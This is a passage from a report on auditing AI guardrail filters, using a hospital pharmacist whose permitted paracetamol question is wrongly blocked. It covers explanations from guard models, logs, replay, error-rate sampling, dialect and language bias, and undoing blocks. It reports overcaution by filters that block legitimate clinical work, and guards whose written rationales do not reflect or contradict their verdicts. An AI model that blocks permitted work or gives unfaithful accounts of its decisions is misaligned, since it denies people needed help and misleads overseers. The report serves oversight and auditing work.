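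Here *L*ₚ is the error on whole prompts and *L*ₑ is the error on individual words. Training also adjusts σₚ and σₑ. A larger σ gives its task less weight, and the log terms penalize large σ values to discourage training from ignoring either task.

Within each task, LEG multiplies the usual penalty for a poor prediction by 1 + δ(1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The factor δ measures how one-sided a word's uses are in the training data. It is the difference between the word's safe and unsafe uses, divided by the total. If "kill" occurs 90 times as an unsafe word and 10 times as a safe one, δ is 0.8. If γ is 2 and the model gives the correct label for "kill" in "How to kill someone?" a probability of 0.5, the penalty rises by 20%. In "How to kill a computer process?" the correct label is "safe", which goes against the word's usual use, so δ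 is set to zero and the penalty stays the same. For whole prompts, LEG calculates δ from the words whose labels match the prompt's. This weighting helped modestly, improving the results in 22 of 36 comparisons.

LEG comes in versions with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, so it is much smaller than guard models with billions. The table shows F1 scores for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset each time. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items the model catches, and its maximum is 100.

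| Dataset | Verdict | Highlights compared with GPT-4o-mini's labels | Highlights compared with one human expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 66.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 75.8 | 58.4 |
| ToxicChat | 78.6 | 66.0 | 50.4 |

The verdicts are competitive. WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model, scored 88.9 on WildGuardMix. But the highlight scores measure only plausibility, and the expert marked just 50 prompts from each dataset.

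Islam and Surdeanu also compared LEG with LIME and SHAP, two standard methods that estimate each word's influence by removing words and seeing how the verdict changes. On AEGIS2.0, LIME scored 32 and SHAP 46, far below LEG's 80. But people use LIME and SHAP to find the words a classifier relied on, even unexpected ones, so the low scores may mean either that the methods failed or that the classifier relied on words GPT-4o-mini would not have marked.

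To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then reran the prompt. On AEGIS2.0, the verdict's F1 score fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix, it fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 with three words masked.

The paper concludes that the explanations are faithful, but its test supports only the weaker claim that the verdict depends partly on the highlighted words. The test resembles the comprehensiveness test but lacks a matching sufficiency test and a comparison with random words. The WildGuardMix result also suggests that much of the evidence lies outside the top three words.

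LEG judges only prompts, so the hospital would have to retrain it before using it on the pharmacist's answer. The choice of training data would matter a great deal. LEG's largest version wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts containing alarming words after training on WildGuardMix, and 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. If a retrained LEG still blocked the paracetamol answer, the hospital could tell from its highlights that ordinary clinical vocabulary was probably responsible, but not how the guard had weighed that vocabulary against the rest of the answer.

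### Guards that reason before they decide

A written rationale can connect the words to a rule, which highlights can't do. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to write their reasoning before giving a verdict. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with the correct labels and had it write the reasoning, some 460,000 steps in all. They then trained models with one, three and eight billion parameters to imitate that reasoning. Next, they took examples that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and trained it to prefer the outputs that ended in the right verdict. On harmful prompts, the largest model averaged an F1 of 81.1, against 68.5 for Llama Guard 3, which doesn't write its reasoning.

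A language model's next word depends on the words before it, so reasoning can influence a verdict that comes after it. But GPT-4o already had the label for each example, harmful or not, and only had to justify it. A guard trained on such text could reach its verdict immediately and then write a justification for it.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found signs of exactly this, in three experiments:

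- Na trained the same small model on the GuardReasoner data with and without the reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with it and 81.42 without it.
- When a reasoning guard wrote its reasoning afresh for the same text, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases.
- Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to recognise the verdict at the end of the reasoning. The same probe already gave that verdict, with almost the same confidence, when Na applied it to activations from near the beginning.

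In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na repeated the rewriting experiment on a guard that also handles images. The verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

These results make it likely that much of the written reasoning is justification after the fact, but they don't prove it. Fresh versions of the reasoning may make the same good argument in different words and so lead to the same verdict. The probe could predict the verdict from early activations, but different reasoning might still have changed it. A more informative test would be to insert an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the guard's verdict changes to match.

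Reasoning can matter in particular cases even if it rarely changes the average result. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns when to reason, using a reward that compares its verdicts on the same text with and without reasoning. The guard gains 1.5 points when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and loses 1.25 when reasoning spoils a right one. This reward only makes sense if reasoning sometimes changes the verdict.

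An auditor could make the same comparison for a single block. If the guard still blocks the paracetamol answer with reasoning switched off, the block didn't depend on the written rationale. If it blocks the answer only with reasoning switched on, the reasoning affected the decision.

Sometimes the rationale and the verdict openly contradict each other. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning guards may describe a request as harmful and then pass it, or describe a use as permitted and then block it. The pharmacist's log might contain the sentence "This is a routine clinical safety question" followed by a block. Such a contradiction is useful to an auditor because it shows, without further testing, that the rationale doesn't explain the decision.

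Wang and colleagues give the guard the written policy and use a model to score whether its rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. They train the guard only on rationales that score well on both. This reduces contradictions but doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a guard could learn to write rationales that match verdicts it reaches in some other way. To address this, they also identify the parts of the network involved in writing the rationale and in choosing the verdict, and train the guard to preserve the relationship between those parts that they found in consistent examples. Contradictions fell further, although a model still did the scoring.

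### Guards that explain on request

Writing an explanation takes time, and most decisions never need one. The guard models ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard therefore give the verdict first and explain it only on request. The drawback is that an explanation written after the verdict can't have contributed to it.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the benefit of reasoning before the verdict without the delay. Its guard reasons in intermediate steps, feeding its hidden state, a vector of activations, back in as the next input instead of writing the steps in words. It takes at most six steps and stops early if it calculates a probability above 0.7 that the reasoning is finished. The eight-billion-parameter version takes 1.6 steps on average, whereas GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens (words or pieces of words).

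The researchers started from GuardReasoner and replaced its written reasoning with hidden states in three stages, first for judging the request, then for detecting a refusal, and finally for judging the answer. A separate one-billion-parameter model writes explanations on request, taking the text and the guard's hidden states as input. They trained it on shortened versions of GPT-4o's rationales.

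The table gives the times that Liu, Li and colleagues report for guards with eight billion parameters.

| Guard | Order | Time for a verdict | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Reasoning, then verdict | 792 ms | None |
| ThinkGuard | Verdict, then explanation | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Verdict, then explanation | 34 ms | 1,159 ms |
| REALGUARD | Hidden reasoning, verdict, then explanation | 57 ms | 245 ms |

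At these speeds, GuardReasoner would need 22 hours to process the 100,000 daily requests in the earlier example. REALGUARD would need about an hour and a half, plus less than five minutes to explain all 1,094 blocks. But the gap depends on the equipment and software. Islam and Surdeanu cite times of no more than 36 ms for GuardReasoner in a different set-up.

REALGUARD was also slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.0. In a controlled comparison, its hidden reasoning improved on verdict-only training by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so the hidden steps do seem to help. Further training with written reasoning improved on verdict-only training by only 0.5 points in the smallest model and 0.7 in the largest, and was 0.2 points worse in the middle one. All these models had already learned from written reasoning, so this is a weaker test than Na's, but the result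 is consistent with Na's finding that writing the reasoning out adds little accuracy.

#### What an "acceptable" explanation shows

The language model Qwen3.5-27B rated up to 87.73% of REALGUARD's explanations acceptable, and people who checked 386 explanations agreed with its rating 94.8% of the time. But the standard was lenient, since an explanation could be brief, incomplete or somewhat general as long as it didn't seriously misdescribe the text. Qwen had also shortened the rationales used to train the explaining model, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style.

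A more serious problem is that the explaining model can write acceptable explanations without seeing inside the guard. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a version that read only the text, and Qwen still judged 83.75% of its explanations acceptable. Access to the guard's hidden states added only about four percentage points. Someone who knew nothing about the guard could read the pharmacist's answer, guess why a filter might block it, and produce an acceptable explanation most of the time. An acceptable rating is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it is very weak evidence of why this guard blocked this answer.

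Liu, Li and colleagues themselves warn that usefulness to reviewers "does not establish causal faithfulness" and that fluent explanations can support wrong decisions. One of their examples is close to the pharmacist's work. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the assistant answers that it isn't, although an overdose of digoxin can kill. The guard passed the answer, and the explaining model described it as factual information without negative implications.

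#### Reconstructing both sides of the argument

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) takes a similar approach with a guard called LR-GUARD. The guard has 32 internal slots: eight for the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, eight for the most plausible harmful one, and sixteen for comparing them. It processes all the slots in one pass and can later reconstruct each group as text. For the pharmacist's question, a reviewer might see "a clinician checking a safety limit" beside "a person planning an overdose". Seeing both would make a misreading easier to spot than seeing only the case for the block.

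One person checked 100 reconstructions. In 85, the conclusion matched the guard's verdict. In the other 15, a reviewer would have read an argument that didn't lead to the actual decision. All three parts of the reconstruction preserved the meaning of the original reasoning in 72 cases, but that reasoning came from LR-GUARD's teacher, another guard model. A good score therefore shows that the reconstruction resembles what the teacher wrote, which may not be what drove LR-GUARD's verdict.

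An experiment on the slots gives better evidence about the verdict. The researchers replaced the activations in the slots with those from a different prompt. This generally lowered the guard's confidence in the correct verdict when the other prompt had the opposite label, and raised it on average when the label was the same. The slots therefore influence the decision, but it remains unproven that the reconstructed sentences describe the part of the slots' contents that mattered.

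### Guards that read the main model's activations

Na used a probe to check a guard's reasoning, but a probe can also serve as the guard. As the main model reads a question or writes an answer, the probe calculates

block score = *s*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is a vector of the main model's activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and *s* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This costs very little, because the main model has to compute *h* anyway. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ guardrail combines such probes with separate guard models.

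The last step of the decision is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone with the activations and weights can recalculate the score exactly. If the probe runs after every word, the hospital can also see where the score crossed the threshold, perhaps at the dose or at "liver failure". That location is only a clue to what raised the score, because the activations at one word also reflect everything before it.

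Calculating the probe's score exactly does not show what the probe has learned to detect. Its weights capture whatever distinguished harmful from harmless examples in training, which might be an intention to self-harm, any mention of overdose, or merely the vocabulary of poisoning. To tell these apart, researchers have to test the probe on examples where they differ, such as toxicology notes with no sign of intent and veiled requests that never name a drug. If the notes score high and the requests score low, the label "self-harm" is misleading, even if the hospital can recalculate the score exactly.

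An auditor can rerun the probe only with access to the model's activations. A hospital that runs its own model can save them, but one that uses a model through a provider's service usually receives only text, so its auditor has to test the filter from outside instead.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Deletion tests are hard to apply to written rationales, because a rationale may depend on something other than particular words in the text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also describes them as unsuitable for explanations in ordinary language. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer predicts the model's response to a slightly changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation is faithful,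 the predictions should improve.

The paper reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 result that methods which calculate each word's influence give more faithful explanations than asking a model to explain itself. These findings are compatible because an explanation can contain useful information and still be less reliable than another source. Neither finding concerns guard models specifically, but an auditor can apply the prediction test to guard models.

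Suppose a guard blocks the paracetamol answer with this rationale: "It states a harmful dose, and nothing indicates that the reader is a clinician." If the rationale is accurate, the answer should pass if the auditor removes the dose, and also if the auditor instead adds a line identifying the reader as a hospital pharmacist. In a hypothetical result, removing the dose lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.35, but adding the line lowers it only to 0.95. This supports the stated reason about the dose but not the one about the clinician, so the hospital would gain little by sending staff job titles to this guard in that form.

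Counterfactual explanations are the easiest kind to check, because each one is a prediction. If the explanation is that the answer would pass without the dose, the auditor can remove the dose and rerun the guardrail, provided the hospital has kept the original answer and the same version of the guardrail. If the edited answer passes, that doesn't give the whole reason the original failed, since several unrelated changes may each bring the score below the threshold.

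Some of those changes are also useless to the person asking. Removing the dose would get the answer past the filter, but the dose is the one thing the pharmacist wanted to know. A change in the context, such as a verified staff login, would help far more if it changed the guard's decision. Because each counterfactual describes a way past the filter, the hospital might tell the pharmacist only about changes that require proof of identity.

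## The record an auditor needs

A month after the paracetamol block, an auditor visits the hospital to find out whether that block was correct under the policy then in force, how often the assistant's blocks are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for some groups, languages or topics. The auditor can answer the first question from one complete record. Estimating error rates requires a random sample of records, including records of answers that the filter let through.

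### What to store for each block

To judge the block, the auditor has to read the question and the withheld answer beside the policy as it stood that day. To find out why the block happened, the auditor also needs the filter's version, score and threshold. The hospital's record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | The pharmacist's block |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:17 |
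| Input | The question, the earlier conversation and any attached files; user's job title not supplied to the filter |
| Withheld output | The full answer about paracetamol |
| Layer | The hospital's output check |
| Policy version | 3.2, rule 4: no help with self-harm; clinical questions from staff permitted |
| Guard model version | 1.8, with a fingerprint of the model file |
| Score and threshold | 0.8 for self-harm, against 0.7 |
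| Rationale | The dose, "overdose" and "liver failure", highlighted by the guard |
| Message shown | "I can't help with that" |
| Override | Medicines safety officer released the answer at 11:05 as a clinical question from staff |

The filter followed its settings, since 0.8 is above 0.7. But the block was wrong because rule 4 permits clinical questions from staff. The input row suggests this happened because the hospital's software never passed the pharmacist's job title to the filter.

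The record should include the score as well as the verdict, even though the score can seem redundant. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a filter against malicious instructions hidden in text, and nobody could check its block threshold because the system hadn't logged the score. The rule in force also differed from the one the developers had described, so a log should take its settings from the running system, not the documentation. Part of the filter stored earlier inputs, which could affect its verdict on a later text, so the input field includes the earlier conversation.

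If a guard produces a rationale when it decides, the hospital should store it then. Liu and colleagues' REALGUARD writes explanations on request, which requires processing the text again. If the hospital has replaced the guard by then, the auditor will get an explanation of the new guard's decision instead of the original one.

The auditor also needs a history of the settings. Suppose someone lowered the self-harm threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 in September. The paracetamol answer would have passed in August, so the auditor will want to know who approved the change and on what evidence. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose logging approvals and exceptions in the same place as technical events, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Otherwise, they point out, investigators have to reconstruct what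 happened from configuration files, vendor documents and email. They built a small software library to show that such logging is practical, but they leave the question of how auditors would use it to later research.

### Protecting the log from edits and gaps

A log is weak evidence if the hospital could have edited it after the complaint. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from some data, and practically any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

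*h*ᵢ = *H*(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the record of the paracetamol block, the record no longer matches its stored hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the next record, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, or delete the newest records, which would leave a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its own chain can't detect when the newest records are missing. The hospital can largely solve both problems by sending the latest hash to an outsider every day.

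*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) adds a digitally signed receipt for each decision the system records. A pharmacist who kept the receipt could later challenge the hospital to produce the matching record. Returning the receipt before the record was on disk took 0.14 milliseconds, but a crash before the record reached the disk could erase it. Waiting for the disk took 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. A hospital with 100,000 requests a day averages little more than one a second, well within the capacity of the safer option.

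Beshane tested only a simple text-matching policy on one computer. A signature proves only that whoever holds the key signed the record, not that the filter ran as described.

Records can disappear by accident too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of records vanished silently when two processes wrote to one log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If the system numbers each record before writing it, the auditor can at least see the gaps.

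### Replaying the decision

Replay means running the stored text through the filter again. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes running today's system on an old input from reconstructing the original decision under the policy version in force at the time. If today's filter passes the paracetamol answer, the hospital may have fixed the problem, but the result doesn't show whether the filter followed its settings in October.

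A consistent filter is not necessarily a good one. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that a system can score perfectly on reproducibility by always giving the same default answer, so a filter that blocked everything would pass any replay test.

To reconstruct the October decision, the hospital has to keep the guard model itself, the threshold, any written instructions the guard received, and the software that prepared the text. Even then, the score may differ slightly, because computers round decimal numbers and the order of an addition can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch affects the order of the additions. Setting the temperature to zero,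 so that a model always picks its most likely next word, doesn't remove this variation.

The differences are usually too small to matter for a numerical score, but they can change the verdict of a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" when the two words are almost equally likely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same material repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. These models were comparing the quality of answers, so the rates for guard models may differ.

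A hospital that runs its own guard can avoid much of this variation. *Instability Floors* (2026) found no variation in three of four locally run models at temperature zero. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found that apparent changes in refusals disappeared when the software did its calculations in the same order regardless of the batch.

For the paracetamol block, a replayed score of 0.79 would confirm the record for practical purposes, while 0.55 would need an explanation. If the recorded score had been 0.7004, the verdict might change between runs, so the auditor should run the replay many times and report how often it ends in a block.

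### When a provider changes the filter silently

If the guard runs on a provider's servers, the hospital can't freeze it. The provider may change the model or its settings without changing the name, and the old version may no longer exist by the time of the audit. If the replay gives 0.55, the guard may have changed, the stored text may differ from the original, or the recorded score may be false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes the same difficulty and adds that none of the studies it reviewed recorded everything an auditor would need to reconstruct a decision.

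Silent changes also make published error rates unreliable, because the provider may have since replaced the filter they describe. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine use version labels, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None ties its content policy to a particular model version, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the system now running is the one described in its safety report. The providers may keep better records internally, but the hospital's auditor can't see them.

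Freezing versions is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall note that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied how often hosted models change. They sent the letter "x" to 189 models every hour, recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, and looked for lasting shifts. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. They couldn't confirm what had happened, and some shifts may reflect new hardware. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details and two others didn't reply.

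Chauvin and colleagues monitored main models, but the hospital could monitor its guard model in the same way. It could send the guard a fixed set of texts every night, including the paracetamol answer, and record the scores. A sudden shift would show roughly when the filter changed, even if the provider never announced it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends similar tests, with results grouped by type of risk because an overall average can hide a change in one category. The hospital should first check its contract, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

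### Estimating how often blocks are wrong

At 1,094 blocks a day, a month's log holds about 33,000 blocks, more than anyone will read. The auditor can instead draw 300 at random and ask reviewers who know the policy to judge each one.

Suppose 60 of the 300 are wrong, which would be a far better result than the 91% in the earlier calculation. The estimated share is 20%. With *p* for that share and *n* for the size of the sample, the usual 95% interval is

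*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives 20% ± 4.5 points, or about 15.5% to 24.5%. If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A sample of 1,200 with the same share of errors would halve the width, to between 17.7% and 22.3%. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend a refinement called the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for rates near zero. Here it gives 15.9% to 24.9%.

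If none of the 300 blocks is wrong, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which can't be right. A better method is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce such a sample. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that all 300 blocks are correct is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of blocks are wrong.

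These intervals account only for sampling error. They don't cover reviewers' mistakes or disagreements about what the policy means, which can be large. In the French part of a hate-speech test that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless examples as hateful. Two reviewers should therefore judge each block separately, without seeing the guard's score, and the auditor should report how often they disagree.

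### Why the auditor must also sample what passed

The share of blocks that are wrong doesn't show how often people with permitted questions get blocked. Suppose pharmacists account for 1,000 of the 99,900 permitted requests in the earlier example, and the blocks fall like this:

| | Permitted requests | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong | Share of permitted requests blocked |
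|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 5% |
| Other staff | 98,900 | 949 | 90 | 91% | 1% |

The filter blocks pharmacists' permitted questions about five times as often as the other group's, but an auditor who looked only at blocks would conclude that it treats both groups alike. To see the difference, the auditor needs to know how many permitted questions each group asked, including the majority that passed.

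Missed violations are so rare that a simple random sample of what passed is unlikely to include any. In the example, the filter passes 98,906 requests, and 5 of them break the policy. A sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none of the 5. The auditor could then conclude only that violations make up at most about 1% of what passed, or nearly 1,000 requests. Since the filter caught 95 violations, the auditor couldn't tell whether it catches almost all of them or fewer than one in ten.

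The auditor can do better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose 1,000 passed answers scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the auditor checks 250 of them. Each checked answer represents four, so one violation in the sample suggests about four in that range, though an estimate based on one violation is rough. This works only if the hospital logs scores for passed answers too. The auditor still needs to check some low-scoring answers, because a guard may give a low score to a kind of violation it has never learned to recognise.

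### Which groups, languages and topics get blocked more

Audits of commercial filters have found large differences in error rates. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. One test used 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Perspective, a service from a Google subsidiary, wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments, while Google's Natural Language service flagged 58.4%. But Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic comments and the Natural Language service missed only 1.8%, so comparing only wrong flags would have favoured the more lenient filter.

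The errors also depended on whom a text was about. Google's service flagged 385 texts in a partly machine-written set of 400 about Jewish people. Half of the set was harmless, so the service must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. They found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Three of the five companies didn't disclose their model's date, so a later auditor can't tell whether the results still apply.

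A filter's decision can depend as much on how people write as on their subject. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts for image generators in five English dialects. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount didn't account for the pattern, so the filter was probably reacting to the dialects themselves.

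OpenAI's moderation service had a different problem, catching 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English but about 25% in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues largely removed the bias in the open filter by retraining it on equal amounts of each dialect. The exact figures are less certain than the existence of a gap, because real speakers may write differently from a language model's imitation of them.

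An audit that examines only blocked texts can mislead, as Sabadin and colleagues' tests of five open systems in eleven languages show. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with eight billion parameters, wrongly flagged 19.9% of harmless texts in Hindi written with Latin letters, its lowest rate in any language. In the same language, it missed 77.1% of hateful texts that contained no slurs or insults, compared with 8.6% in English. It seems to have flagged few harmless texts because it could interpret little of the text. Qwen3Guard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, so the test fell outside its intended use. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

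A hospital can't assume that a guard errs in the same direction in every language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested translated requests to AI agents and found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much. The guards that blocked too little were all smaller. Tests in English showed neither problem.

An auditor who compares many groups will find gaps in their measured error rates even when the true rates are equal. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. The auditor can estimate how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the language labels many times and measuring the gap after each shuffle. About 200 cases per language are usually enough to detect one language with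 an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. The 300 blocks that gave a decent overall estimate are therefore far too few to compare ten languages or departments.

### Keeping the text without exposing people

These audits depend on text that the hospital may not want, or be allowed, to keep. The pharmacist's question, for example, could come with a patient's notes. The auditor can usually compare error rates across languages and topics using the text itself, but comparing them by ethnicity or age requires more personal data.

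Some companies also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them. The hospital can still keep its own log, but it may never have received an answer that the provider's filter withheld. The contract would have to require the provider to send back the withheld text, or at least the score and version. Without the text, an auditor can confirm that the score of 0.8 is above the 0.7 threshold but can't judge whether the block was correct.

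Storing a hash instead of the text is a partial remedy. If the pharmacist kept a copy of the question, the auditor can check whether it matches the record. This doesn't work for the withheld answer, because nobody outside the system ever had a copy, and asking the model again may produce a different one. Beshane warns that hashes also don't hide text that someone can guess. A colleague could calculate the hash of "At what dose does paracetamol damage the liver?" and search the log for it. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

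Redaction keeps more of the evidence. The hospital can remove names and patient numbers and leave the clinical content. Because the edited text may get a different score, the hospital should run the redacted copy through the guard straight away and store both scores. If the copy also scores about 0.8, an auditor can use it for replay.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with links to fuller records under stricter access controls. An auditor would request the full text of particular blocks, and the system would record who opened it. This protects staff from casual browsing by colleagues, but the sensitive text still exists and could leak.

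Deleting the text after a short period limits that risk. The hospital could keep the full text of every block and a sample of passed answers for 90 days, and have reviewers judge a random selection before deletion. It could then keep the scores, settings and reviewers' verdicts for years. Later auditors could still calculate error rates from these, but they would have to trust the reviewers' judgements. If the pharmacist complained on day 91, though, nobody could check whether that block was correct unless someone had already asked the hospital to preserve the record.

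## Reversibility: undoing a wrong block

In the hospital's audit record, a medicines safety officer released the paracetamol answer 23 minutes after the filter blocked it. The pharmacist got the dose, but nobody changed the filter, so it would block the next pharmacist who asked. People use "reversal" for three different remedies:

1. Release gives one person the answer that the filter withheld.
2. Rollback returns the policy, threshold or guard model to an earlier version, so that the filter stops repeating the mistake.
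3. Repair deals with what the block caused, such as a late treatment or a half-finished task.

A hospital can release wrongly blocked answers by hand without changing the blocking threshold. If it does change the threshold, people whose answers were already blocked still won't receive them unless someone reruns the stored answers and sends out those that now pass. Neither remedy helps a patient whose treatment has already started late.

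### How soon a release has to come

Suppose the pharmacist asked because a patient had swallowed a large number of paracetamol tablets. The antidote is acetylcysteine. *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury*, a review of 34 studies, found that it was effective in preventing deaths when treatment began within 8 hours of the overdose and no later than 24. Even within that window, the antidote works less well the later it starts, as *Delayed Administration of N-Acetylcysteine Blunts Recovery After an Acetaminophen Overdose Unlike 4-Methylpyrazole* explains.

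If the patient took the tablets at 3:30 in the morning, the first eight hours end at 11:30. A release at 11:05 leaves 25 minutes of that period, and a release the next morning comes after the full 24 hours. A real pharmacist would have consulted a reference book or a poisons service long before then, but that should not count in the filter's favor.

A block is therefore reversible only if the person gets the answer while it is still useful. Time to reversal should be measured from the block, not from the complaint, because the user also loses the time spent working out that a filter acted. The average can mislead because it leaves out wrong blocks that are never reversed. If reviewers release 60 of 100 wrong blocks within ten minutes and nobody contests the other 40, the average is under ten minutes, yet 40 people never got an answer. A better measure is the share of all wrong blocks that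 the hospital reverses before a deadline, which might be ten minutes for an urgent clinical question and a day for a draft leaflet.

Overriding a block can take too long even when it requires only a phone call. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a prescribing alert that blocked clinicians from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. They could still get the order through, usually by calling the pharmacy. The alert worked much better than the existing warnings. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of alerts, against 13.5% in the comparison group. But four patients who needed one of the drugs got it late, and the university's review board stopped the trial after six months.

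### When a filter stops an agent halfway

Release is a weaker remedy when the assistant is an agent, a model that uses other software to carry out a task in steps. Suppose the pharmacist asks an agent to switch a patient from paracetamol tablets to an intravenous drip. The agent cancels the tablets and messages the ward. It then tries to enter the drip order, which contains a warning about overdose, and the guardrail blocks it.

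The patient now has no paracetamol order. A nurse may restore the tablets before a reviewer releases the drip order an hour later, and the patient could then get both. Before releasing anything, the reviewer has to check what has changed since the block.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own state (its context and the information it has gathered) from the state of the outside world. A system can always return the agent to an earlier state by cutting its context short, but it can only partly restore the outside world, depending on what the agent did.

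To deal with effects on the outside world, developers use compensating actions, which are new actions that cancel the effects of earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 database technique called the saga. When a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, so here it would send the ward a correction and then reinstate the tablets. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that does this from a log of completed steps instead of asking a language model to work out how to undo them. On complex tasks, the language-model approach used about 1.5 to 8 times as many tokens.

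Compensating actions can also go wrong. The ward may have acted on the first message before the correction arrives. The guardrail might also block the order to reinstate the tablets, for the same reason it blocked the drip. If the system restores the agent's memory to a point before it sent something, the agent may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this action replay, and also describes restored agents regaining permissions they had already used up. One defence is a separate record of every action that has reached the outside world, which the system checks before repeating anything.

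It's safer to check the whole plan before any of it takes effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Cordon that makes changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions until the checks pass. With such a system, the guardrail would have blocked the drip before the agent cancelled the tablets. Few systems offer even basic recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

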